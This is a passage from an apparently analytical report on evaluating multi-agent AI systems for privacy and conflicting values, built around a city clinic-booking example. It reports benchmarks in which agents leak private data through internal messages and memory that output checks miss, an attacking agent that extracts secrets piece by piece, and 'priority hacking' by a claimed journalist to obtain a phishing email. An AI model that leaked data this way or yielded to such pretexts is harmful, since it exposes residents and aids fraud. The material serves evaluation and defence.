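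In the clinic example, an agent that puts a resident's diagnosis in a swap request breaks the city's norm that only clinics receive diagnoses. Sending the diagnosis to her clinic would be appropriate. Sending it to another agent might be too, if she had agreed and that agent did not share it further.

The simplest indicator is the share of flows that break the norm of their setting. A flow is one item of information about one person, passed from one sender to one recipient. If an agent asks eight others for an earlier slot and mentions the resident's preferred day, clinic, urgency rating and diagnosis, it creates 4 × 8 = 32 flows. Eight, or 25%, contain the diagnosis and break the norm. If the agent adds four harmless items, the rate drops to 8 of 64, or 12.5%, although eight agents still learn the diagnosis. The city should therefore also publish the number of residents affected.

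People don't always agree on privacy norms. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) contains 265 scenarios in which colleagues share one agent system. It labels each item of information twice, once for whether the task requires it and once for who may see it. To schedule a meeting, for example, the system has to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that she is seeing a doctor. Human annotators agreed with the first label in 86.5% of cases and with the second in 80.6%, so a small measured difference between two systems may depend on who did the labelling.

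The table lists proposed indicators for the three levels.

| Level | Indicator | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Norm-breaking flow rate | Flows from the agent that break a norm, divided by all flows of personal information it starts in a week |
| Group | Onward-disclosure rate | Protected items that agents receive from one another and pass to an unauthorised recipient, divided by all protected items they receive from one another in a population run |
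| System | Identification rate | Share of residents whom some recipient could narrow down to fewer than five people by joining everything it has received |
| | Privacy budget spent | Total ε (a measure of privacy loss, defined below) of all statistics released about the same residents in a year |

### Leaks that the final output does not show

An agent system can leak private data in messages between its agents even when its output to the user, the easiest part to test, reveals none. In an audit of healthcare systems, *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) found a scheduling agent that returned a harmless appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to the agent that verified the booking.

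The study used 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. In each, one agent coordinated the work and another carried it out. The agents had a "vault" of sensitive fields, typically 29, of which the task required about three. Any field that appeared but wasn't needed counted as a leak. The five models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

| Where the evaluator looked | Share of runs with at least one leak |
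|---|---|
| Final output, one agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Calls to outside tools | 62–86%, depending on the model (100 scenarios each) |

When outputs, messages and memory are all counted, 68.9% of the two-agent runs leaked something, but an evaluator who read only the outputs would conclude that adding a second agent improved privacy. El Yagoubi and colleagues write that output-only audits miss 41.7% of violations. This understates their finding, because 41.7% is a share of all runs, including those without leaks. An output-only audit would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked.

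Messages leaked in 69.3% of the runs without any attack, because the agents passed on more than they had to. The data therefore don't support the paper's suggestion that attacks on the agents explain much of the high rate for messages.

The exact rates are less certain. El Yagoubi and colleagues call them lower bounds because their detector missed some leaks. In a test on short segments, it missed 6.6% of the leaks but also flagged 4.8% of the harmless segments. If the same error rates apply to whole runs, the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below about 40% and too low when it is above that. The 27.2% for outputs may therefore be too high, and the 68.8% for messages may be too low.

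Every memory leak occurred in a run that also leaked through a message or the output, so checking memory revealed no additional runs with leaks. But a memory entry may reappear in a later conversation. *Loose Lips* (2026) presents a benchmark for dialogue between agents with persistent memory, a setting that AgentLeak does not test separately.

El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that an unnecessary field in an internal message may never reach an outsider. Their rates measure oversharing, not harm, and don't depend on who received the information. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) show why the recipient matters. They ran 485 scenarios with different numbers and arrangements of agents. Protected information appeared somewhere in 60.6–62.8% of cases whatever the arrangement, but disclosure to the agents added in the larger arrangements rose from 0% to as much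 as 52.2%. The starting figure had to be 0% because the smallest arrangement had no added agents, but an indicator that ignored recipients would have shown almost no change.

Applying a recipient-based indicator takes extra work because, of the seven kinds of record that Ogundoyin and Ikram examined, only messages between agents and reads from shared memory identify a recipient. For tool calls, logs and stored files, the city would have to find out separately who can read them.

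Protecting privacy can also reduce the share of tasks that agents complete. In one of El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests, filters on the final output reduced output leaks from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. A filter on messages and memory reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. When the researchers prevented agents from sharing any sensitive data, the agents completed only 35–65% of tasks.

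A filter that considers the recipient can preserve more useful messages than blanket removal of sensitive items. Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter reduced unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25%, nearly as low as blanket removal (28.3%). Their filter kept 94.1% of authorised disclosures, compared with 20.5% under blanket removal. Nearly all the remaining leaks were items the detector had failed to recognise, so better detection would help more than stricter rules.

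### When the secret affects the task

An agent can often protect a secret by not mentioning it. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) makes this harder with 200 negotiations among three to seven agents, each with private facts that affect what it can accept. In one, an official's agent urgently needs an agreement on electricity supply because of a new data centre that it must not mention. Each agent initially knows only its own secrets. A language model later reads the whole transcript and judges whether someone could infer the secrets from it. This judgement doesn't separate private messages from group messages, so *MAGPIE* has no separate leak rates for the two.

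In *MAGPIE*, GPT-5 agents leaked 35.1% of the private items when they weren't told what was private, and 25.0% when they had explicit instructions. (The abstract wrongly gives 35.1% as the figure for explicit instructions.) Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 56.0% and 50.7% in the same two conditions. Most leaks were hints, and with explicit instructions GPT-5 fully disclosed only 5% of the items.

The agents rarely reached an agreement. GPT-4 did so most often, in 13.5% of negotiations, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never did. Juneja and colleagues see a trade-off between privacy and success, because proposals tended to satisfy more of the task's requirements when agents leaked more. But the trade-off isn't inevitable, since GPT-5 leaked the least and generally satisfied the most requirements.

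The design of MAGPIE also makes some leaks hard to avoid, since it guarantees a solution only if the agents know one another's private facts. Gupta and colleagues made sure that every task in their benchmark could be solved without inappropriate disclosure. Agents still leaked, more often when an irrelevant fact looked useful for the task, and these leaks are better evidence of poor judgment than those in MAGPIE. Splitting the data among several agents reduced the violations considerably, but mostly because the agents shared less of everything, including what they needed.

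Agents may leak the most private information when they work with other agents of the same user. *AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) contains more than 300 scenarios in which separate agents handle a user's health, finances, social life and other matters. Each agent sees only its part of the user's data. Without privacy instructions, the eight models leaked 40–67% of the private items when agents of the same user worked together. They leaked 14–29% between agents of different users, 16–30% in group chats and 8–10% in competition. The tasks also differed, so the relationship between the agents may not explain the whole gap.

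Wang and Jiang conclude that more capable models complete tasks better but also leak more. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 Mini fit this pattern. Kimi K2.5 had the highest leak rate among teammates (67%) and completed 93% of tasks, while GPT-5 Mini had the lowest leak rate (40%) and completed 68%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an exception because it completed the most tasks (94%), yet its leak rate among teammates (50%) was slightly below average.

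The paper also reports an "abstraction paradox", in which teaching agents vague ways to refer to a secret can make them mention it more. Full privacy instructions lowered leakage from 36% to 32% in two-party settings but raised it from 11% to 13% in larger ones. Complete disclosures dropped sharply in both settings, while hints became more common.

Part of this paradox comes from the scoring. In one scenario, friends plan a hike with Sarah, who is having chemotherapy. The list of acceptable phrases includes "health considerations that limit activity intensity", but the scoring guide counts "medical reasons for needing lighter activity" as a partial leak, so an agent could follow its instructions and still lose points. Wang and Jiang argue that the judge can't be responsible for the paradox, since it didn't know which agents had instructions, but the list and the scoring guide still contradict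 each other. Evaluators should report hints and complete disclosures separately, and check that permitted phrases don't count as either.

### Harmless fragments

Several permitted flows can together reveal a secret that none of them contains. Suppose the city replaces residents' names with booking numbers. One agent sends a travel service a resident's booking number and postcode, a second sends the number and birth date, and a third sends the number and the name of an addiction clinic. Each message follows the norms, but an employee of the service can join them by booking number, match the postcode and birth date to a name in a public register, and learn who is going to the clinic.

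If the city's 10,000 residents live in 20 postcodes of equal size, the postcode leaves 500 candidates. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, or about 29,200 days, the chance that nobody else in the postcode has the same birth date is

(1 − 1/29,200)^499 = 98%.

The employee can therefore almost always find the name of the person who attends the addiction clinic. In such a small city, the birth date alone would identify about 71% of residents.

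If the agents send only the year of birth, about six residents on average share each combination of postcode and year. Because the groups vary in size, about 13% of residents still belong to a group of fewer than five. And if everyone in a group attends the same clinic, the employee learns which clinic each of them attends without having to tell them apart.

Language-model agents often miss this danger. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) distributed tables among agents in 119 scenarios. One agent might know which customer number belongs to which name, another what each customer bought, and a third which products relate to which illnesses. An attacking agent then questioned them one by one. All the leaks therefore came through their answers, and there was no second channel to compare.

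When the agents reasoned step by step before answering, the attacker obtained the secret from Qwen3-32B agents in 68.9% of cases and from Gemini 2.5 Pro agents in 65.9%. Harmless questions that required combining information in the same way succeeded at identical rates. So the 31% and 34% of attacks that Patil and colleagues count as blocked were probably ordinary failures to find an answer, and the reasoning seems to have given no protection. GPT-5 agents did distinguish attacks from harmless questions, with success rates of 29.5% and 63.6% respectively.

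Patil and colleagues also told agents to estimate what the questioner already knew and wanted. The success rate of attacks fell to 3–11%, but that of harmless questions also fell, to 53–62%. Letting the agents share a record of earlier questions and giving each agent a veto worked better overall, with attacks succeeding in 10–14% of cases and harmless questions in 66–70%. The attacker had a correct plan from the start, so real attackers would probably succeed less often. Sensitive information also accumulates in the shared record.

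### A privacy budget

The city can't list every register that someone might join with its data. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that doesn't require such a list, because it limits how much any output can depend on one person. A procedure M has this property if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for every set of possible outputs S and every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, one resident's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

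Procedures usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise. To publish the number of late appointments with ε = 0.1, for instance, the city could add noise that changes the count by 10 on average.

Suppose each of the 100 booking agents publishes one such statistic about all 10,000 residents. Each agent stays within its own limit of 0.1, but under basic composition the losses add up to 100 × 0.1 = 10. One resident's data could then make some combination of results e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely, so the guarantee is too weak to protect residents much. The limit therefore has to apply to the total loss of the whole system. If the city allows a total of 1, each agent gets 0.01, and the average error of its count grows from 10 to 100.

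Basic composition gives a worst-case total of 10. A more refined formula lowers this to about 5.9 if the city accepts a 1-in-100,000 chance that the bound fails. If each agent's statistic covers only its own 100 residents, nobody appears in more than one statistic, so the privacy loss for each resident remains 0.1. The evaluator therefore needs a record of each statistic's ε and which residents it covers.

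The guarantee holds regardless of what else an attacker knows or later learns. It doesn't hide facts about groups. If a statistic shows that nearly all patients of a clinic have an addiction, anyone who sees a resident walk in can infer that the resident probably has one. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything that an agent discloses outside the procedure, such as a diagnosis in a swap request.

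Free-text messages rarely satisfy the definition of differential privacy because their usefulness depends on one person's data. If an agent writes "diabetes" only when the resident's file says so, the message has zero probability under a file without that diagnosis, and no finite ε satisfies the inequality. Language models choose their words with some randomness, but that randomness usually isn't calibrated to a privacy budget. Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter can add noise calibrated to a budget to some values, but it rewrites or removes text whose meaning is sensitive, and those edits don't provide an ε. A city could use the privacy budget for published statistics and, for messages, count the information flows that break norms.

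### The cost of measuring

Counting these flows requires reading the agents' messages, and a complete archive would contain more about the residents than any single agent has. Logs also record data that agents do not send. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' smaller test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed unnecessary sensitive data to outside tools in 74% of scenarios, but such data appeared in its logs in 85%. Under contextual integrity, the evaluator is a recipient too. If the evaluator uses a commercial language model to judge the messages, the company that runs the model is also a recipient. The count should include flows to these recipients, and those flows need their own norms.

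Using invented residents avoids much of the problem. El Yagoubi and colleagues could publish their raw logs because the people in the scenarios weren't real. In a live system, the city could add a few invented residents and read only the messages about them, as long as it returned their appointments in time for someone else to use. A judge would have to read those messages in full. Searching them for a unique marker placed in the residents' files would not be enough, because exact copies of markers made up only 8% of the leaks that AgentLeak detected, while 82% were paraphrases or similar disclosures.

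For real residents, software could check each message as an agent sends it and store only the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the verdict. Nobody could then recheck a verdict, so the city should keep a small random sample of full messages for human reviewers and delete it after a fixed period. Safety investigators may want a longer period, since they need the messages to reconstruct an incident.

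## Conflicting values and combined scores

No single retention period for the agents' messages is best for both privacy and safety, so someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. An evaluator needs the same kind of decision before scoring any task in which two values conflict, and again before combining the scores for several values into one.

### What counts as the right answer

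Suppose the city reconsiders its ban on diagnoses in swap requests. In one month, agents handle 100 tasks in which disclosing an urgent resident's diagnosis would probably get her an earlier appointment. The resident has consented to disclosure in 50 of these tasks. The agents disclose the diagnosis in 25 of the 50 tasks with consent and in 5 of the 50 without. The table shows how the agents score on four standards.

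| Standard | Right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | Safety comes before privacy, so always disclose | 30 of 100 right |
| Rule for the context | Disclose with consent, otherwise withhold | 70 of 100 right |
| Spread of human judgements | Disclose as often as residents would (60% in a survey) | 30%, so 30 points too low |
| Acceptable range | Withhold, or disclose with consent | 95 of 100 right |

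A fixed ranking of values is the easiest standard to apply. *Geometry of Values* (2026) presents ethical dilemmas in five languages and assumes that a stated preference between values gives each dilemma exactly one resolution. Models without special training followed such a preference poorly when it was in the prompt, and some of their choices depended on the order of the options. An evaluator should therefore present the options in both orders. The main weakness of a fixed ranking is that it ignores how much of each value is at stake. If safety always comes before privacy, an agent should disclose a diagnosis even for a tiny safety benefit, such as bringing an appointment forward by ten minutes.

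*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes models that present a spectrum of reasonable answers, models that users can steer towards a perspective, and models whose answers match the spread of views in a population. Matching the spread makes more sense for a model meant to represent public opinion than for booking agents. An agent that matched the survey perfectly would disclose 60 of the 100 diagnoses, possibly including those of residents who had objected. The city would do better to use the survey when it writes the rule.

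An acceptable range avoids penalising agents for choices on which reasonable people differ, but it can be too lenient. An agent that never disclosed anything would score 100 out of 100, even though it would pass up every earlier appointment that required disclosure. The city would have to report this score together with the share of residents with urgent needs whom the clinics saw in time.

### Priorities that change with context

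*Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's priorities as a "priority graph", whose nodes are values and instructions. An arrow runs from one node to another if the model favours the first when the two conflict in a given context. Each context has its own graph, so the arrows can change direction. A novelist may want a model to put creativity above factual accuracy, for example, while a historian would want the opposite. A booking agent could reasonably put privacy above speed for a routine check-up and do the reverse for a suspected stroke. An evaluator who averaged the two cases might conclude that the agent was indifferent between privacy and speed.

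If an agent's priorities depend on context, people can invent a context to get the priorities they want. Tang and colleagues call this "priority hacking". In their example, a user claims to be a journalist investigating a company that dumps toxic waste, and asks for a phishing email to obtain the company's documents. A model that normally refuses to write phishing emails may agree for the sake of justice. Tang and colleagues suggest that agents check such claims against trusted outside sources and return to a safe default order of priorities if a claim turns out to be false.

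The paper reports no experiments. The check would probably work poorly in the paper's own example, because a genuine investigation wouldn't have appeared in the news yet. It would work better for booking agents, since a clinic can compare a claim of urgency with the nurse's rating. To measure the problem, an evaluator could give agents the same task with a true, a false and an uncheckable claim of urgency, and count how often each version changes which value they favour.

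### Contradictions in the written standard

Sometimes an agent can't give the right answer because the standard contradicts itself. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such contradictions in OpenAI's model specification, which sets out how its models should behave. They sampled 150,000 pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

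Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. A language model rated, from 0 to 6, how strongly each answer favoured each value, and the researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of these ratings. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios.

They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the specification. If two rules contradict each other, every possible answer breaks one of them, so all five models should fail. All five failed in 0.7% of the scenarios on which they disagreed least and in 9.7% of those on which they disagreed most. Some failures occurred because the instruction to assume good intentions conflicted with the safety rules when a request could serve either legitimate research or a dangerous purpose.

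All five models can also fail when a compliant answer exists but none of them finds it. The share of true contradictions is therefore probably lower than 9.7%, provided that the judges were right. That condition matters because the 9.7% comes from a majority vote of three language models, and it rises to 49.4% if one objection is enough to fail an answer. The judges agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 out of 1 after correction for chance. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge passed the answer because nothing in it was false, while another objected to what it left out. Zhang and colleagues attribute most such splits to ambiguous rules rather than careless judging, and use them to find rules that need rewriting.

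Agreement among models does not show that a standard is clear or that the models follow it. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification says that no topic is off limits. All the models also refused to explain how to build a gun from household items. All of these refusals passed, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe, and the specification gave the judges no basis for preferring the more helpful answers.

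The city should test its own standard this way before it tests any agents. If one rule requires operators to delete all messages within a week and another requires them to keep evidence of incidents for three months, every operator that has an incident will break a rule.

### Conflicts between value tiers

Rules from different value tiers can also conflict. Suppose a national law entitles residents to know why they got a late appointment, while the firm that runs the booking agents keeps its methods confidential. In Zeng and colleagues' scheme, higher tiers constrain lower ones, so the national law prevails and the agent has to explain why the appointment was late.

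The two rules may still be compatible. The agent could tell a resident that earlier requests had filled all the slots before day 11, which gives her a reason without revealing the firm's software. An evaluator should first look for an action that satisfies both rules, and treat the task as a conflict only if no such action exists. Otherwise an agent could hand over the firm's code and get full marks for obeying the higher tier. A vague answer shouldn't get full marks either. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a user asked how a bank's loan algorithm worked, and the model declined to reveal any bank's confidential method but described a simplified example. That answer may be enough for a curious student, but not for a rejected applicant who has a legal right to reasons.

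The order of the tiers is less helpful when a broad value conflicts with a specific law. Privacy is in the macro tier and a national duty to report infectious diseases is in the meso tier, so an agent that applied the order literally would keep an infection secret. It is more sensible to treat the law as one country's decision about how to reconcile privacy with public health, and to let the macro value override it only when the law is plainly abusive. The tiers also can't settle a conflict between two national laws, or between laws of two countries whose residents use the same agents.

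### Priorities that run in a circle

The city might avoid these problems by asking a government, an industry body and a firm to agree on a single ranking. Suppose they rank the three values as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Safety | Equity | Privacy |
| Industry body | Equity | Privacy | Safety |
| Firm | Privacy | Safety | Equity |

The government and the firm put safety above equity, the government and the industry body put equity above privacy, and the industry body and the firm put privacy above safety. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, although each body's own ranking is consistent.

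If the bodies vote on two values first and then vote between the winner and the third, the value left out of the first vote wins. For example, safety wins if the first vote is between equity and privacy. Equity and privacy can each win in the same way, so whoever sets the order of the votes can get their own first choice.

A single agent's priorities can also be circular. Suppose an agent faces 30 tasks for each pair of values. Safety beats equity 20 to 10, equity beats privacy 20 to 10, and privacy beats safety 20 to 10. Dong and colleagues ranked values with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each value a strength so that its expected number of wins equals its actual number. Each value wins 30 of its 60 tasks, so all three strengths are equal and the model predicts 15 to 15 for every pair. The model would tend to give the same result for an agent that chose at random, even though this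 agent favors one value in each pair.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) explains that the Bradley–Terry model always makes a circle equally likely in both directions. With the agent's actual frequencies, three choices form the circle above with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%, and the reverse circle with probability of about 4%. The model gives 12.5% for each.

An evaluator can detect the circle by comparing the predicted wins with the actual ones. The chi-squared statistic adds up (actual − predicted)²/predicted over all six win counts, which gives 6 × 25/15 = 10. If the Bradley–Terry model were right, a value this high would occur only about 0.2% of the time. With 6 tasks per pair and results of 4 to 2, the statistic would be 2. A value at least that high would occur by chance about 16% of the time, so a small test could easily miss the circle. *The Covariate-Assisted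 Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) presents a model that estimates circular preferences separately from the strengths.

People sometimes make circular choices too, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) notes that researchers disagree about how often this happens. According to *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), it can happen when different aspects of the same options matter in different comparisons. For example, an agent might respond to a deadline when comparing one pair of values and to an explicit instruction when comparing another.

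Mixing contexts can also produce a circle, for example if most of the tasks that set safety against equity involve emergencies and most of those that set privacy against safety involve routine visits. Pooling choices across contexts can instead create a ranking that doesn't exist in any of them. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested language models on pairs of moral violations in several sets of scenarios. The pooled choices formed a consistent ranking, but it didn't match the choices in any individual set.

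An invented agent shows how this can happen. Safety beats equity 80% of the time in both emergencies and routine tasks.

| | Emergencies | Routine tasks | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety beats privacy | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Equity beats privacy | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Resulting order | Safety, equity, privacy | Privacy, safety, equity | Safety, privacy, equity |

A city that relied on the pooled order would be wrong about both kinds of task. The evaluator should check for a consistent order within each context before publishing an order for the agent.

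### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble with combining rankings isn't limited to majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one complete, consistent ranking. With a finite number of voters, at least two, no such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- If every voter prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
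- The collective order of two options depends only on how the voters order those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose preferences always prevail.

The three bodies therefore can't adopt a ranking procedure that is sure to satisfy these conditions whatever they prefer. Majority voting won't always produce a circle, though. If each body picked one of the six possible rankings at random, it would do so in only 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. Real preferences aren't random. In this example, the circle would disappear if the firm moved safety to the top of its list. The theorem also doesn't show that human values are incoherent or that nobody can align an AI system with them.

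Rankings do not show how strongly each body holds its preferences, and the theorem does not cover procedures that use this information. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes budget allocation, a method in which experts divide a fixed number of points among the indicators. Suppose each body divides 100 points in line with its ranking.

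| | Safety | Equity | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Industry body | 25 | 40 | 35 |
| Firm | 40 | 15 | 45 |
| Total | 125 | 85 | 90 |

Safety now comes first, followed by privacy and equity. But the points only help if they mean the same thing to everyone and the bodies assign them honestly. For example, if the firm put all 100 of its points on privacy, privacy would come first with 145 points to 85 for safety.

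### Values without a common scale

Dividing points also assumes that safety, equity and privacy can be weighed on one scale. Two values are incommensurable if no such scale exists. Suppose a resident can't say whether a late appointment or a leaked diagnosis would be worse for her. If they were equally bad, making the appointment an hour less late should make it the less bad option, but she may still be unable to choose. Philosophers use this "small-improvement argument" to suggest that some options are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to one another.

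Tang and colleagues similarly describe many value conflicts as "philosophically irreducible" and note that different people and cultures reach different conclusions. Disagreement is fairly weak evidence that a conflict is irreducible, because people also disagree about questions that have an answer. Tang and colleagues leave open whether a model should refuse to decide, present several perspectives or let the user set its priorities. A booking agent that refuses to decide still affects the outcome, because someone else may take the slot in the meantime.

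The best reply to the claim that values are incommensurable is that people have to choose between them anyway, and inconsistent choices needlessly sacrifice both. Suppose the northern clinics let agents leak ten diagnoses to get one more urgent resident seen in time, while the southern clinics won't accept even two leaks for the same benefit. If the northern clinics made one fewer such trade and the southern clinics made one more, at two leaks, the city would help just as many urgent residents with eight fewer leaks. To avoid this, the city needs a consistent rate of exchange between leaks and late appointments, at least where leaks and delays are about equally serious across clinics.

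The reply shows that the city should act as if the two values had a common scale, but it does not show that such a scale exists or which rate is correct. Many rates might be defensible, so the rate built into a combined score is a decision that the city should be able to explain and revise.

### Means, minimums and thresholds

Suppose the city has to choose between two systems of booking agents and has converted its indicators into scores from 0 to 1. System A scores 0.95 for safety, 0.90 for equity and 0.40 for privacy. System B scores 0.74 for all three.

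| Method | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.75 | 0.74 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.70 | 0.74 | B |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.74 | B |
| Number of values on which the system leads | 2 | 1 | A |
| Threshold of 0.50 for every value | Fails | Passes | B |
| Pareto comparison | Better on two values | Better on one value | Neither |

The arithmetic mean is a compensatory score, so a good result on one value can offset a bad result on another. The geometric mean, here the cube root of the product of the three scores, is more sensitive to low scores. Raising system A's privacy score by 0.01 increases its geometric mean more than twice as much as raising its safety score by the same amount. The OECD handbook notes that geometric means therefore give people a stronger incentive to work on their weakest areas.

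But the geometric mean is still compensatory. With perfect scores for safety and equity, system A would beat system B if its privacy score were only 0.41. Both means belong to a family called power means,

M_r = [(1/n) Σ x_i^r]^(1/r),

where n is the number of scores x_i. Setting r = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, letting r approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and letting it fall towards minus infinity gives the minimum. System A wins if r is above about 0.79 and loses if it is below. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) point out that power means share the arithmetic mean's problem of compensation, so choosing a different r only changes how much compensation the city allows.

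*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) found that people strongly preferred compromises that maximise the product of different groups' benefits over those that maximise the sum. A product ranks systems in the same order as a geometric mean with equal weights. However, the study concerned compromises between groups of people, and the same people might feel differently about offsetting a privacy breach with better safety.

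The minimum allows no compensation, but it depends only on the worst score. A system with 0.74 for privacy and perfect scores for safety and equity would rank no higher than system B. Counting the values on which each system leads also prevents a large surplus from offsetting a deficit, but it favours system A because it does not measure how far A trails on privacy. With three or more systems, pairwise comparisons using this count can also form a cycle, like the votes of the three bodies, where the first system beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first.

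Minimum thresholds are easier to justify because the city can tie each one to a promise, such as a limit on the share of residents whose diagnoses leak. But if the privacy threshold is 0.5, a system that scores 0.49 fails and one that scores 0.51 passes, even though the difference may be random error. If several systems pass, the city also needs another way to choose between them.

A Pareto comparison uses no weights or thresholds. It ranks one system above another only if that system is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. This rule is hard to dispute, but it often can't rank the two systems. If their scores were unrelated, one would rank above the other in a quarter of comparisons on three values, but in only 1 of 2,048 comparisons on the 12 safety, equity and privacy indicators proposed so far.

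All of these methods except the Pareto comparison and the count of leads also depend on how the city converts its measurements into scores. Suppose 6% of system A's information flows and 2.6% of system B's break a privacy norm, and the city scores a rate of 10% as 0. The privacy scores are then the 0.40 and 0.74 used above. If the city instead scored a rate of 20% as 0, the same rates of violation would give privacy scores of 0.70 and 0.87, and system A would have the higher geometric mean as well, at 0.84 to system B's 0.78.

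### Choosing the weights

The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements" and adds that weighting everything equally is still a choice of weights. Equal weights on indicators can also give values unequal weights. If the city averaged the 12 indicators directly, safety would get 42% of the weight because it has five indicators, privacy 33% with four, and equity 25% with three. Using several indicators that measure nearly the same thing also gives that thing extra weight.

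A sensitivity analysis shows how much the result depends on such choices. With an arithmetic mean and equal weights for safety and equity, system A wins if privacy has less than about 35% of the total weight. Weighting all three values equally gives privacy 33%, so a shift of about two percentage points can reverse the decision. If every possible combination of the three weights were equally likely, system A would win 58% of the time. With a geometric mean, A wins only if privacy has less than about 27% of the weight. The city could publish these limits so that residents can see which weights would change the result.

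The three bodies' points, divided by 300, give weights of 42% for safety, 28% for equity and 30% for privacy. System A then wins on the arithmetic mean by 0.77 to 0.74 and loses on the geometric mean by 0.72 to 0.74. Averaging the weights looks neutral, but *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) shows that it isn't. If u_i lists the weights of stakeholder i, x lists the scores of an outcome and m is the number of stakeholders, then

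(1/m) Σ (u_i · x) = ū · x,

where ū is the average of the weights and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. The outcome that does best on the average weights is therefore the one with the highest average satisfaction. This is a utilitarian choice, and it allows a large gain for some stakeholders to outweigh a loss for others.

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, offer a range of alternatives. They look for the consensus x that minimises

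[Σ w_i |x_i − x|^p]^(1/p),

where x_i is the position of participant i and w_i is that participant's influence. With p = 1, which they call utilitarian, the consensus minimises total disagreement. With p = 2 it is the weighted average, and with p = ∞, which they call egalitarian, it minimises the largest single disagreement.

They illustrate the method with survey data from 34 European countries. The share of people in a country who consider religion important serves as its preference for religiosity over permissiveness, and a consensus above 0.5 favours religiosity. With p = 1, the consensus is 0.504 if all countries have equal influence and 0.444 if influence depends on population, so the preferred value changes from religiosity to permissiveness. With p = ∞, the consensus is 0.58 in both cases, because the weights drop out of the formula.

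Lera-Leri and colleagues present this only as an illustration, but the published data show two problems with it. First, with equal influence, 17 countries are below 0.5 and 17 above, so any number from 0.48 to 0.51 minimises total disagreement equally well. The 0.504 is therefore not evidence of a preference for religiosity. Second, protecting the participant who disagrees most can give two extreme participants all the influence. The egalitarian result of 0.58 is the midpoint between Czechia at 0.22 and Georgia at 0.94, and the other 32 countries could change their views considerably without affecting it.

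A consensus may also represent nobody. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of friends deciding how to travel. One gives a private car 7 out of 7 on every value and car sharing 1, and another does the reverse. Averaging these two sets of ratings gives both options 4 on every value, which suggests that the two friends are indifferent, though neither is. The paper's method instead lets people state how far they would move from their own position, and forms several groups that each reach their own agreement.

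In two case studies with real survey data, this gave individuals substantially higher utility than a single consensus. Some of the improvement is automatic, because a smaller group can stay closer to its members' views, and a group of one matches its member's views exactly. The approach suits decisions that residents can make separately, such as whether their own agent may disclose a diagnosis, but it can't settle the booking rule, which all 10,000 residents share.

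### Leaving the scores uncombined

Combining scores across levels can hide a failure even more effectively than combining them across values. In the original clinic example, all 100 agents pass on fairness and the system fails, so an evaluator who averaged the 101 results would report a pass rate of 99%.

The OECD warns that users often misinterpret composite indexes because they can't see how the indexes were produced. Its handbook recommends breaking a composite down into its components to show what drives it. In one example, a technology index gives Finland 74 points and Japan 70, but Finland scores 19 for patents and 86 for the internet, while Japan scores 100 and 21. A government that wanted to improve its country's position would learn much more from the component scores than from the totals.

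An uncombined table has drawbacks too. Readers may apply their own weights without noticing, or pick out the row that suits them, and dozens of rows can be as hard to interpret as a single number. The city can buy only one booking system, and the table doesn't determine which one. The most defensible procedure is probably to reject systems that miss a minimum threshold at any level, then remove any system that is worse than another on some value and better on none. The city can then compare the rest in a short table with one row for each value and level. If it still wants a combined score to choose between them, it should fix the formula and weights in advance.

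## Sampling, validity and the cost of repeated evaluation

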